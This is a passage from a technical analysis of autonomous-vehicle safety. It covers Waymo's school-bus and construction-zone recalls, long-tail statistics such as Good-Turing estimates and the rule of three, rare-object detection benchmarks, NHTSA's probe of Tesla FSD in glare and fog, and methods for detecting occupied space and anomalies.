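The school-bus recall covers software versions from August 20 to November 5, 2025, because a particular update caused the behaviour. The construction-zone recall covers a much longer period, applying to systems made between May 17, 2022, and May 19, 2026, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*. That suggests the software had a gap for years, which showed up within months of the freeway service opening.

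The recall covered 3,871 systems (NHTSA, 2026). On June 16, Waymo began installing software that detects construction zones and avoids entering them, and it returned to freeways on June 25, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*. The California DMV's freeway ban followed less than five months later.

### Emergency scenes

In July 2026 NHTSA warned the industry about automated vehicles interfering with first responders. A robotaxi can stop correctly for every object in view and still interfere, if it stops where a crew needs to work or an engine needs to pass. Some of San Francisco's complaints about Cruise were about this. Tesla's crashes into parked fire engines were almost the reverse problem, because the cars braked too late or not at all.

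Stopping is normally safe, but the right action at a fire depends on information that an object detector does not supply. A police officer's raised hand overrides a green light. A hose across the road is low enough to drive over, but a car's weight can cut off the water. The car has to move for a fire engine approaching from behind, possibly through a red light, but has to stay back or turn round when an engine is parked across the road.

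These demands have been foreseeable at least since NHTSA's 2016 policy, which expected systems to handle emergency vehicles. They are also in tension with the rule for school buses. Waymo's cars passed stop arms because of a feature meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, which is what fire crews want. A developer who responds to the warning by making cars clear the road faster will have to check that they still wait for children at school buses.

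### Whether Waymo could exclude these scenes

Nothing in the published filings indicates that a car left its declared domain. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo whether the cars in each school-bus incident were inside the domain. In its recall notice, Waymo blamed the software and did not name any domain condition that the cars had violated. The road, speed, light and weather were ordinary in Austin on January 12, and freeways were a declared road type when the cars drove into the construction zones. These failures happened inside the domain by the second question of the test.

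Judged by the third question, these were known limitations. School buses stop on American streets every school day, and the law on passing them is old and clear. Waymo may not have known in August 2025 that its new prediction method would clash with the priority feature, but it could easily have found out by running the new version on its many recorded encounters with stopped buses. It told Education Week that its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. Road works are just as familiar, and after April 19 Waymo knew that its cars were missing closure signs.

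Some of these scenes can nevertheless be kept out of a domain, if the limit is something the company can look up.

| Possible limit | How a company can check it | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| No driving at school-run hours | Clock | Austin's schools asked for this; Waymo kept driving |
| No freeways | Map | Stopped on May 19, 2026, and resumed on June 25 |
| No driving where floods are likely | Forecasts and map | Tightened its weather limits by April 20, 2026 |
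| No school buses with signals on | Only by recognising the bus and its signals | No such limit |
| No freshly coned lanes | Only by recognising the cones | No such limit |

Another recall concerned flooded roads. On faster roads, a Waymo might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This too was a failure to act properly on something the car had detected. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo had no full remedy yet, and as an interim measure it narrowed the conditions in which the cars operate and updated their maps.

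Austin's request would have worked in the same way. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. That restriction depends only on the time of day, so it would have cut *p*, the frequency of such scenes, without any improvement in perception. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo on November 24 to ask whether it had met the request or planned to. District police said that Waymo had refused.

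The limit would have kept Waymo's cars off every street in the city for more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours, to avoid school bus stops that occupy a few streets for a minute at a time. Waymo could reasonably have thought this out of proportion to a fault that had caused no recorded injury and for which it believed it had a fix. That argument became weaker after the December 1 violation, and a narrower limit was available. Waymo could have asked the district for its bus routes and timetables and kept its cars off those streets at those times. This would have reduced service somewhat but would not have required better software.

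### Repairing one case at a time

The Next Web counted the construction-zone recall as Waymo's sixth, and Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reported that it was the second in just over a month. Each recall addressed a problem that had already occurred on the road.

Correcting a fleet's software has an advantage over the way human drivers improve. Waymo corrected 3,067 cars in 12 days, and the correction stays in every car, whereas fining one driver does little to teach the next. But shared software can also repeat a mistake across the fleet. Seven cars running the same software entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day, and the others were likely to misread whatever the first had misread.

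A correction for one situation can also cause errors in another. The August 2025 release was meant to improve prediction, but it caused a previously harmless feature for priority vehicles to send cars past school buses. At least some of the Bay Area cars may have entered the road works because the software was avoiding a different hazard. A planner with *n* rules that can each call for a different action has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that may conflict, which is 190 pairs for 20 rules and 780 for 40. Most pairs never apply in the same scene, but a developer who adds a rule for one rare scene has to check how it behaves in all the others.

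A fix may also be too narrow to prevent similar failures. After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving in Phoenix and worked on closed ramps. A month later, its cars failed at closed lanes in another city. To an engineer, closed ramps and closed lanes are different problems, with different signs and geometry. A human driver would see both as road works and would need to learn only once to stay out of the closed section.

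Developers can prevent some of these failures by testing each new version against every past failure. Such tests would catch an update that undid the school-bus correction, but they would have caught the August fault only if they had already included stopped school buses. They also do little to prevent errors by remote staff, such as the agent in Michigan who answered "No". Waymo validated its November correction before installing it, but its cars still passed stopped school buses afterwards.

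## How often new situations keep appearing inside a fixed domain

How much a fleet can improve by fixing one problem at a time, as Waymo has done, depends on how many kinds of problems its domain contains and how rare each kind is. Koopman made this argument in a June 2018 position paper, *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*. In the abstract, which he posted in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he wrote that a heavy tail (or long tail) of surprises could defeat a "simplistic drive/fail/fix development process".

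### Two fleets with the same rate of surprises

Once every million miles, each of two hypothetical fleets meets a situation that its software handles dangerously. The short-tailed fleet faces ten kinds of such situation, and each kind turns up once in 10 million miles. The long-tailed fleet faces 100,000 kinds, and each turns up once in 100 billion miles. Engineers at both companies fix the software for each kind as soon as a car first meets it, and every fix works.

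Let λ be the rate of surprises before any repairs and *K* the number of equally common kinds. After *T* miles, the chance that a particular kind has not yet appeared is e^(−λ*T*/*K*). Only those kinds can still cause surprises, so the rate falls to

λ · e^(−λ*T*/*K*).

| Miles driven | Miles between surprises, ten kinds | Miles between surprises, 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 million |
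| 10 million | 2.7 million | 1 million |
| 100 million | 22 billion | 1 million |
| 1 billion | Practically no surprises left | 1.01 million |
| 100 billion | Practically no surprises left | 2.7 million |

With ten kinds of situation, almost no problems remain after 100 million miles. With 100,000 kinds, a billion miles and almost 1,000 successful repairs make little difference, because 99 percent of the kinds have yet to appear. Koopman (2018) made the same comparison in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, using 100 kinds instead of ten, and got the same 1.01 million miles for the long tail.

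The short-tailed fleet has to drive about 7 million miles to double the distance between surprises, and the long-tailed fleet about 69 billion. Waymo's fleet drove about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that pace, the short-tailed fleet would need less than a month and the long-tailed fleet more than 650 years.

Real domains contain both common and rare kinds of surprise. In *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), Koopman describes a 90/10 rule, in which the most common 10 percent of kinds cause 90 percent of the problems. Suppose that ten kinds account for nine tenths of a fleet's surprises and 100,000 others account for the rest. After 100 million miles of finding surprises and fixing their causes, the fleet drives about 10 million miles between surprises, up from about 1 million at the start. After a billion miles, it still drives about 10 million. Extrapolating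 from the early progress would be badly wrong, which is why Koopman called the effect a ceiling.

Assuming that every repair works is optimistic, as the later school-bus incidents suggest. If half of all repairs failed, the short-tailed fleet would need twice as many miles to reach the same point. The long-tailed fleet would barely be affected, because its repairs achieve little even when they work.

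### Estimating how often the next event will be new

Engineers can estimate how often a fleet will meet a new kind of situation from the number of kinds it has met exactly once, even though they cannot count the kinds it has not met. The mathematician I. J. Good published this method, known as the Good–Turing estimate, in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) introduces the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws *n* balls, putting each one back, and wants to know the chance that the next ball will be a new colour.

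If colour *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that the next ball has a new colour is, on average,

Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ.

The expected number of colours that came up exactly once is Σ *n* *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by *n* gives almost the same sum as before. The only difference is one factor of (1 − *p*ᵢ), which is close to 1 for anything rare. So if *N*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once,

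chance that the next event is of an unseen kind ≈ *N*₁ / *n*.

Suppose engineers log 10,000 unusual events, sort them into kinds, and find that 1,200 kinds occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is 1,200 / 10,000, or 12 percent. If the fleet logs an unusual event every 1,000 miles, it will meet a new kind about every 8,300 miles.

The estimate would differ between the two imaginary fleets. If the engineers at both companies had recorded surprises for a billion miles without repairing anything, each company would have logged about 1,000. In the short-tailed fleet, each of the ten kinds would have appeared about 100 times and none just once, so the estimate would be zero. In the long-tailed fleet, about 990 kinds would have appeared just once, so the estimate would be 99 percent.

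A new kind of situation need not be dangerous. A car that has never encountered a sofa on the road may still detect a large obstacle and stop. Good–Turing estimates how often an unseen situation *z* turns up, but the harm also depends on *e*, the probability that the software misperceives it. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort events. If they log "animal" as one kind, they will soon stop finding new kinds, but if they separate a dog on a lead from a dog pulling a skateboard, they will keep finding kinds seen only once. The categories should match how the software responds, which engineers can only partly know.

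One sighting is also rarely enough to train a network. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate for unseen situations to include those that appear too few times in a system's data for it to be reliable. If 1,200 kinds occurred once, 400 twice and 200 three times in 10,000 events, the chance that the next event belongs to a kind seen fewer than three times is about (1,200 + 2 × 400 + 3 × 200) / 10,000, or 26 percent. That is more than double the 12 percent chance of a wholly new kind.

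### The rule of three

A different calculation applies to a specific hazard that a fleet has never met. If the hazard occurs at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of not meeting it in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* miles without the hazard, engineers can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

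The bound is weak when a fleet has driven few miles. If Cruise's cars had finished their 5 million miles without the San Francisco crash, the rule would have excluded only rates above one such collision in 1.7 million miles, which is at least five times the rate Cruise later estimated. To show with 95 percent confidence that a hazard occurs less than once in 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without it occurring. In a 2018 talk, Koopman similarly recommended testing for three to ten times the target distance between mishaps.

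Adding up these bounds greatly overestimates the rate of surprises across the whole tail. After a billion miles, the long-tailed fleet has about 99,000 unseen kinds, each with an upper bound of 3 per billion miles, so the bounds add up to almost 300 surprises per million miles. The true figure is about one. The rule works much better as a single bound on how often any new kind appears. If a fleet drives a million miles without meeting a new kind, new kinds are probably appearing less than once in 330,000 miles. For a fleet that covers two million miles a week, that still allows up to six new kinds a week. Koopman makes the same point without the arithmetic, arguing that a long stretch without new cases shows that searching has become expensive, not that none are left.

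### What happens to the estimates in a new city

Both calculations assume that events are independent and that future events will occur under the same conditions as the recorded ones. They also assume that somebody notices and logs each event, which fails when a car misreads a scene and drives on without any sign of trouble.

Sightings are not independent, because some surprises affect many cars at once. Koopman, Kane and Black, in a 2019 paper excerpted on Koopman's blog, list Halloween costumes, blizzards, wildfires and clock changes as examples. When seven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes on the same day, they added seven sightings to the log, but if the same road works misled several of them, the fleet met fewer than seven separate situations. Such clusters make the Good–Turing estimate too low, because situations that would have been seen once are seen several times.

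The Good–Turing estimate's shortfall is easier to check in text than on roads. *Forking* (2026) used the estimate to predict how often new text would continue a short phrase in a way not found in the training text. For phrases seen up to 1,000 times, the predictions were 86 to 94 percent of the measured share. The estimate fell short by a similar amount between two halves of the same training text, so a difference between old and new text cannot be the only cause. If driving events cluster to a similar degree, an estimate of 12 percent should be 13 or 14 percent.

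The assumption of an unchanging world fails more seriously when a fleet enters a new city. Koopman describes a self-driving test vehicle that went to Australia, where its software misjudged the distance to kangaroos because it assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground. Smaller local differences matter too. Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* mentions families walking to worship on Friday evenings and chairs that residents leave out to hold parking spaces.

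Suppose 12 percent of the unusual events a fleet meets in its home cities are new, and the fleet moves a fifth of its cars to a city where 40 percent are new. The share across the fleet rises to 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 40 = 17.6 percent. Engineers could not have predicted the 40 percent from the home record, so they have to start a separate count in each new city, and ideally in each season.

This change is hard to detect from the declared domain. Adding a city enlarges the map, but the permitted road types, speeds, light and weather may stay the same even though the mix of undeclared attributes *z* changes.

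### Accuracy on rare classes that have labels

Researchers can directly measure how well software recognises objects that have a label but few training examples, which is a related problem. Most of this work uses two public datasets. nuScenes contains 1,000 city driving scenes of about 20 seconds each, recorded with lidar and six cameras. Argoverse 2 contains 1,000 scenes of 15 seconds each and labels 26 categories.

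Object detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP). A detector proposes boxes around objects, each with a label and a confidence level. Precision is the share of its boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Average precision combines the two over all confidence levels, and mAP averages the result over the classes, with 100 as a perfect score. On nuScenes, a box counts as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the real object's centre, and the score is averaged over four such distances, from 0.5 to 4 metres. The scores of common and rare classes can fairly be compared, but a score of 28 does not mean that the detector finds 28 percent of objects.

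The 18-class version of nuScenes groups its classes as common, medium or rare. *FOMO-3D* (2026), by Yang, Tu and colleagues at the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto, has the highest score on the rare classes. *SemLT3D* (2026) has the best camera-only result.

| Detector | Sensors | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 |
| CMT | Lidar and cameras | 79.9 | 53.0 | 4.8 |
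| MMLF, previous best on rare classes | Lidar and cameras | 77.9 | 59.4 | 20.0 |
| FOMO-3D | Lidar and cameras | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 |
| SemLT3D, small image network | Cameras | 50.9 | 34.6 | 6.0 |
| SemLT3D, larger image network | Cameras | 62.1 | 40.6 | 20.8 |

CMT and FOMO-3D score the same on common classes, but FOMO-3D scores almost six times as high on rare ones. A developer who tested only on cars and adults would miss this difference. FOMO-3D still scores much lower for children (29.8) than for adults (90.7), though the earlier methods in Yang and colleagues' comparison scored no higher than 8.8 for children.

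Part of that gap is confusion between similar classes. Yang and colleagues show a scene in which a lidar-only detector labels a child as an adult. This counts as an error in the score, though most cars would still brake. But such mix-ups can lead to a wrong predicted path, as in Tempe.

On Argoverse 2, the best lidar detector in *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection* (2025) scores 42.6 overall. It reaches 79.0 for ordinary vehicles and 75.9 for pedestrians, but 33.7 for dogs, 7.8 for wheelchairs and zero for trailers that carry message boards. FSDv2, an older detector with a lower overall score, scores 17.1 for wheelchairs, so a higher average does not guarantee a higher score for every class. Besides rarity, variation in shape within a class also makes detection difficult. Even on the standard nuScenes test, which scores only ten classes, *MambaFusion* (2026) reports 90.1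 for cars but 32.8 for construction vehicles, a class that includes diggers, cranes and rollers.

These datasets are tiny compared with a commercial fleet's records. The nuScenes scenes total less than six hours of driving, and Waymo's cars pass more children in a day than nuScenes contains. The scores show how steeply accuracy falls when examples are scarce, not how well a robotaxi recognises children. A larger fleet has the same shortage of examples for rarer things.

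### Waymo's long-tail driving set

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that Waymo built to test end-to-end systems on rare situations. In a check of the selection method, an automatic search using rules and a large AI model reduced 6.4 million miles of driving logs to 6,888. Human reviewers rejected about 70 percent of those miles, leaving 0.03 percent of the original mileage. At that rate, a fleet that drives two million miles a week would cover about 600 such miles a week.

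The dataset's 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long, include construction zones, cyclists losing control, debris, animals, and emergency vehicles blocking the road. Some cities appear only in the test portion, so a system has to handle places absent from its training data.

Since several paths may be reasonable in one scene, Xu and colleagues score a plan against human judgement. Raters grade three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10, deducting points for danger, illegality, slow reactions, needless braking and inefficiency. A plan gets a rated path's grade if it is close enough to that path three and five seconds ahead. At five seconds and at 25 miles per hour or more, the limits are 7.2 metres lengthwise and 1.8 metres sideways. Beyond the limits, the grade falls tenfold for each additional multiple of the allowed distance. A plan 2.16 metres to the side of a path graded 10 is a fifth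 beyond the sideways limit and gets 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. The scoring method keeps the best result from the three paths, averages the two moments, and sets a minimum score of 4.

| System | Date | Score on the hidden test set |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | 2025 | 7.543 |
| Poutine | 2025 | 7.986 |
| DriveMA, larger version | May 2026 | 8.079 |
| Guided Alpamayo 1.5 | October 2026 | 8.135 |
| GGDriver | November 2026 | 8.110 |

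*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports the top score. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a language model that also takes in camera images and outputs a driving path, often after writing down its reasoning. The method starts from a VLA called Alpamayo 1.5 and adjusts at each step how strongly the written reasoning steers the path. *GGDriver* (2026), by contrast, is a small planner without a language model that learned by imitating recorded driving.

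The best score has risen by only 0.15 points since Poutine's in 2025. This may be because rare situations are still hard to handle, or because the score itself is limited, since in some scenes even the best of the rated paths earned just 6. The average doesn't show how errors are spread. A system would score 8.1 if every plan earned 8.1, but also if 82 percent earned 9 and the other 18 percent were wrong enough to earn the minimum of 4. On the scenes that Waymo selected as especially challenging, the smaller version of *DriveMA* (2026) scored 7.25, compared with 8.06 overall. The car never drives its plan in the test, so the score cannot show whether a small error would grow or the car would recover.

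### Whether scale shortens the tail

The arithmetic of the two fleets treats every kind of situation as a separate problem. Developers who expect larger models, simulation and fleet data to solve the long tail dispute that premise, because a network that has learned from billions of images may cope with a scene that no car has ever recorded. Their case is strong if one improvement covers many kinds at once. For the long-tailed fleet, suppose that each repair also fixes a group of similar kinds that the cars have not yet met:

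| Kinds that each repair covers | Miles between surprises after 1 billion miles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 million |
| 10 | 1.1 million |
| 100 | 2.7 million |
| 1,000 | 22 billion |

Generalisation makes little difference until it is very broad, and then it nearly removes the problem. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far a repair or a larger model generalises beyond its training data. Uber's decision to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed applied to every relabelled object, but Waymo's work on closed ramps did not carry over to closed lanes a month later.

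The best evidence for broad generalisation is an experiment by Yang and colleagues. Their detector uses features from OWL, an image model trained on more than 10 billion pairs of images and text. When they replaced OWL with a detector trained only on driving images, the score on rare classes, where driving data is scarce, fell from 27.6 to 12.2, while the score on common classes stayed at about 80. SemLT3D's improvement from 6.0 to 20.8 with a larger image network is further evidence.

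FOMO-3D is too slow to run in real time, and Yang and colleagues suggest using it to label recorded data until someone compresses it into a smaller model. Its rare-class score is still only about a third of its common-class score. Larger models are not always better at planning either. GGDriver outscored every language-model planner in its developers' comparison. It improved its score by examining the parts of the image along each path it was considering. When its developers made it examine the whole image at full detail, its score on Waymo's validation scenes fell from 8.07 to 7.98.

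A large model may also describe a scene correctly but plan a path that ignores the description, for example near a stopped school bus. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports this mismatch and introduces a set of long-tail scenes from Karlsruhe, the Black Forest and other parts of south-west Germany.

#### More examples, real and synthetic

Developers can also add rare examples to the training data. *VERIA* (2026) inserts synthetic objects into camera images, creates matching lidar points, and checks that each object looks right and has a plausible shape. Training on these examples improved rare-class detection on nuScenes and a Lyft dataset. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) is the company's own account of its commercial system, which diagnoses rare failures and generates training scenes to correct them.

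Simulation generates many variations of the situations engineers think of. Koopman objects that a billion simulated miles can test how the software responds but cannot supply a billion miles' worth of the odd things that happen on roads. Simulated driving would not have exposed the Australian problem unless the simulator included kangaroos. Generative models weaken this objection somewhat because they can combine ordinary things in ways no engineer listed, but someone still has to judge which combinations matter and whether the simulated car behaves like the real one.

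Fleet records can reveal things that nobody thought of, but only if engineers can find them. *SearchAD* (2026) tested how well eight pretrained models could find rare objects in a large collection of driving images. Average precision reaches 100 when every image containing the object ranks ahead of all the others. The best model for each object scored 69.7 for deer, but 12.1 for pushchairs, 8.7 for wheelchairs, 4.3 for horses and less than 0.1 for cats. Waymo's search worked better partly because it used detailed automatic labels, but it too depended on rules for what to look for.

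Training on more data has had mixed results for planning. Among the 2025 systems that Xu and colleagues compared, planners based on language models gained clearly from other driving datasets, while planners of another design gained little. Training on the long-tail segments raised the score of Waymo's own baseline, adapted from a general Gemini model, from 7.14 to 7.22, and from 7.30 to 7.39 when the model could sample several plans.

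In his 2026 essay, Koopman doubts that companies will solve the heavy-tail training problem in the foreseeable future, because the number of cases is practically infinite and because retraining may fail to correct bad behavior in an end-to-end system. For the second reason, he cites Waymo's trouble with school buses. Koopman counts any mistake made without an equipment fault as an edge case, including mistakes about common objects that were scarce in the training data. By the three-question test, however, school buses and road works were known limitations. Their recurrence shows that repairs can fail on a few familiar problems, but it is little evidence of how many unfamiliar ones exist.

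Koopman also accepts that no company needs to catch every case, only enough that the remaining risk is tolerable. He thinks companies are easily a decade from that point, if they can reach it at all, and that they have already conceded this by employing remote assistants for cases their software cannot handle. But an assistant can help only if the car detects that it needs help, and he points out that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in the cases they cannot handle.

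## Detecting poor visibility and unfamiliar objects while driving

A Level 2 system's warning to its driver and a driverless car's call to a remote assistant both depend on the software detecting when it cannot perceive the road reliably. It can do this by monitoring the declared operating conditions, detecting occupied space ahead without identifying what occupies it, or scoring how far a scene differs from its training data.

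### Monitoring the declared conditions

Some conditions are easy to monitor. A car gets its position from satellite navigation and from matching its surroundings to a map, and it gets the time from a clock. Rain sensors, thermometers and weather services cover part of the weather. The software compares each reading with a limit and usually acts only after the reading has stayed beyond that limit for some time, so that spray from one passing lorry does not end the trip.

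Visibility is harder to monitor because the car has to measure it with the sensors that poor visibility impairs. Fog reduces the contrast between an object and its background by a constant fraction per metre, so the contrast at distance *d* is

*C*(*d*) = *C*₀ · e^(−β*d*),

where β describes how thick the fog is. By convention, visibility ends where 5 percent of the contrast is left, at about 3/β. Software can estimate β from lane markings, which all have roughly the same contrast up close. If they keep 55 percent of it at 20 metres and 30 percent at 40 metres, β is ln(55/30)/20, or 0.03 per metre, and visibility is about 100 metres.

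A car should be able to stop within the distance it can see, so that distance determines its maximum speed. The table assumes hard braking at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road.

| Visible distance | Software brakes after 0.5 s | Attentive driver brakes after 1.5 s | Distracted driver brakes after 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 76 mph | 63 mph | 42 mph |
| 50 m | 52 mph | 40 mph | 24 mph |
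| 30 m | 39 mph | 28 mph | 15 mph |

With 50 metres of visibility, a car that brakes automatically is safe at 45 miles per hour, but a car that depends on its driver is not. A maker would therefore do better to declare a minimum visible distance for each speed than to permit or exclude fog altogether.

Low sun drives part of the camera image to maximum brightness, which erases detail there, and software can check whether that part covers the lane ahead. Software can also detect dirt on a lens as a patch that stays still while the scene moves. Developers can train a network on labelled images to recognise fog, glare and dust, but it may miss kinds of haze that were rare in those images.

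When the detection stage finds no objects in a camera image, the road may be empty or visibility may be too poor to show them. Unless the software separately estimates how far the cameras can see, the planner will treat the road as clear in both cases. Radar helps distinguish these cases because glare does not affect it and fog barely does. If radar tracks a moving car that the cameras do not show, the cameras are probably impaired.

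### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system, relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras could not see well enough and alert the driver. NHTSA calls this software a degradation detection system.

On October 17, 2024, NHTSA opened investigation PE24031, covering about 2.4 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD on had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone.

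The fatal crash happened just after 5 p.m. on November 27, 2023, on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, according to the police account in CBS News' *Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system faces probe after pedestrian death*. NHTSA's documents date it to November 28. Two other vehicles had collided, partly because of glare, and were obstructing the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner had stopped to help, and two people from it were directing traffic when a Tesla Model Y hit the Toyota and one of the two, 71-year-old Johna Story. Police did not charge the Tesla's driver because the sun had been in the driver's eyes.

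The sun was shining towards the cameras and also dazzling the driver, who was meant to be the safeguard. An alert would still have been useful if it had come early enough for the driver to slow down. Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case settled on undisclosed terms, according to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

#### What NHTSA found

NHTSA had identified nine crashes by March 18, 2026, when it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that FSD "did not detect common roadway conditions that impaired its visibility", or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it.

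Tesla began working on an update to the degradation detection system on June 28, 2024, seven months after the Arizona crash and one day after it reported that crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It also said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying all such crashes, and the agency thinks this may have led to under-reporting. Nine is therefore probably a minimum, and nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate from it.

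In April 2025 Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability, which it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Using the sensor's raw measurements can preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it cannot recover detail from pixels that have already reached their maximum value. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know which cars had the updated system.

#### The questions still open

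The engineering analysis covers 3,203,754 cars and, according to NHTSA, will examine six more recent incidents. The agency must take this step before it can demand a recall, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 sets of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One set concerns a 2024 update in which Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Another concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. Neither the document nor Tesla's reasons for changing the alert are public.

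In the letter, NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long before disengaging it alerts the driver, and whether it brakes in the meantime. These intervals determine which column of the speed table applies. On August 6 the agency gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the questions, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The agency does not appear to have closed the case or announced a recall since.

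It is unclear whether these crashes were domain violations. NHTSA quotes a post by Elon Musk that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and one by Tesla that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". If those statements define the domain, it includes glare and fog. However, they date from 2025 and 2026, so they do not show what Tesla had declared at the time of the Arizona crash. If a warning about poor visibility in the owner's manual counts as a declared limit, the crashes were domain violations, and the software meant to detect such violations failed. In either case, the weakness was easy to foresee, because the sun is low every morning and evening.

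### Detecting occupied space without naming it

A sofa in the road doesn't violate any of the operating domain's declared conditions, so a system that monitors those conditions cannot detect it. The car can still avoid the sofa without recognising it if the software detects that something solid is in the way.

The usual method divides the space around the car into small boxes and tracks the probability that each one is occupied. A lidar pulse that ends in a box raises the probability, and a pulse that passes through lowers it. If the software starts with even odds and multiplies them by 7/3 for each return and by 2/3 for each pass, three returns in a row give odds of 12.7 to 1, or 93 percent. One return from a raindrop followed by two passes leaves the odds about even. The planner then avoids every box whose probability is above a threshold.

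At Williston, the space beneath the trailer was open, but a lidar on the Model S would have received returns from the trailer's side at windscreen height. A three-dimensional grid would have marked the cells there as occupied without needing a picture of a trailer from the side. This method would also have prevented some of the harm caused in Tempe when Uber's system kept changing its label for Herzberg, because the system located her correctly throughout.

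However, a grid of occupied boxes doesn't predict where an object will go. Herzberg was outside the car's lane until about 1.5 seconds before the impact, so the software also had to estimate how the occupied region was moving. Some newer systems do this by predicting a velocity for each box.

Lidar can also miss small objects. If its beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they are 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, and a block of wood 12 centimetres high can lie between them. The block can still fit between the beams at 40 metres, where they are 14 centimetres apart, but a car travelling at 65 miles per hour needs 60 metres to stop. Cameras have finer resolution but measure distance only indirectly. Camera-only systems therefore usually rely on a network trained to predict which boxes of the space around the car are occupied, and that network can fail on shapes unlike those in its training data.

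The method also responds to things that are harmless to hit, such as steam from a manhole, a plastic bag or a drift of leaves, because they return laser light. It can miss hazards too. A flooded dip can look like a flat surface, and the software would have marked it as free. It would have marked the coned-off freeway lanes that Waymo's cars entered as free as well. That would have been correct, since the lanes were largely empty, but entering them was dangerous because the cones meant they were closed.

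### Scoring how unfamiliar a scene is

The remaining approach, called *out-of-distribution* or *open-set* detection, tries to measure novelty directly. The software marks parts of an image that do not resemble anything in its training data, usually by producing a map with an anomaly score for every pixel.

The simplest score uses the network's confidence. A classifier gives each class a number and converts the numbers into probabilities that add up to one. If "vehicle" gets 8, "person" 2 and "bicycle" 1, the probability of a vehicle is 99.7 percent. The numbers 2, −4 and −5 also give 99.7 percent, because the conversion uses only the differences between classes. An object that matches every class weakly can therefore get the same confidence as one that matches a class strongly. An improved version, the energy score, also uses the overall size of the numbers, which is about 8 in the first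 case and 2 in the second.

PixOOD, a leading method, compares each part of an image with known examples. De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues describe it in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026). A network trained on general photographs turns each patch of 14 by 14 pixels into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. For each of 19 street classes, such as road, car and person, the software computes a class score and the distance to the most similar of 1,000 typical patches. From these it works out *F*, the fraction of the class's training patches that look no more typical than the new one. The anomaly score is

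*s* = 1 − (the largest *F* over all classes).

A patch of sofa scores 0.98 if it looks more typical than 2 percent of the car patches and a smaller percentage of the patches in every other class. A patch of plain tarmac scores 0.40 if it looks more typical than 60 percent of road patches.

Such scores are often patchy within one object. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by averaging the scores within each object outline produced by SAM3, a general model that outlines objects. It computes the scores by estimating the probability density of each location's features under the known classes and treating low density as unfamiliar. SAFe also uses SAM3 to find everything that matches the words "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and sets the anomaly score there to the minimum. This removes false alarms such as a drawing on the road surface, but it could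 also remove a real obstacle, such as a steel plate, if SAM3 labeled it as road.

Scoring by patches can also miss unusual combinations of familiar objects, which matters for the Tempe crash. A coat and a bicycle wheel are both familiar, so a person pushing a bicycle may score as ordinary in every patch even though the combination confuses the classifier.

#### Results on road-anomaly benchmarks

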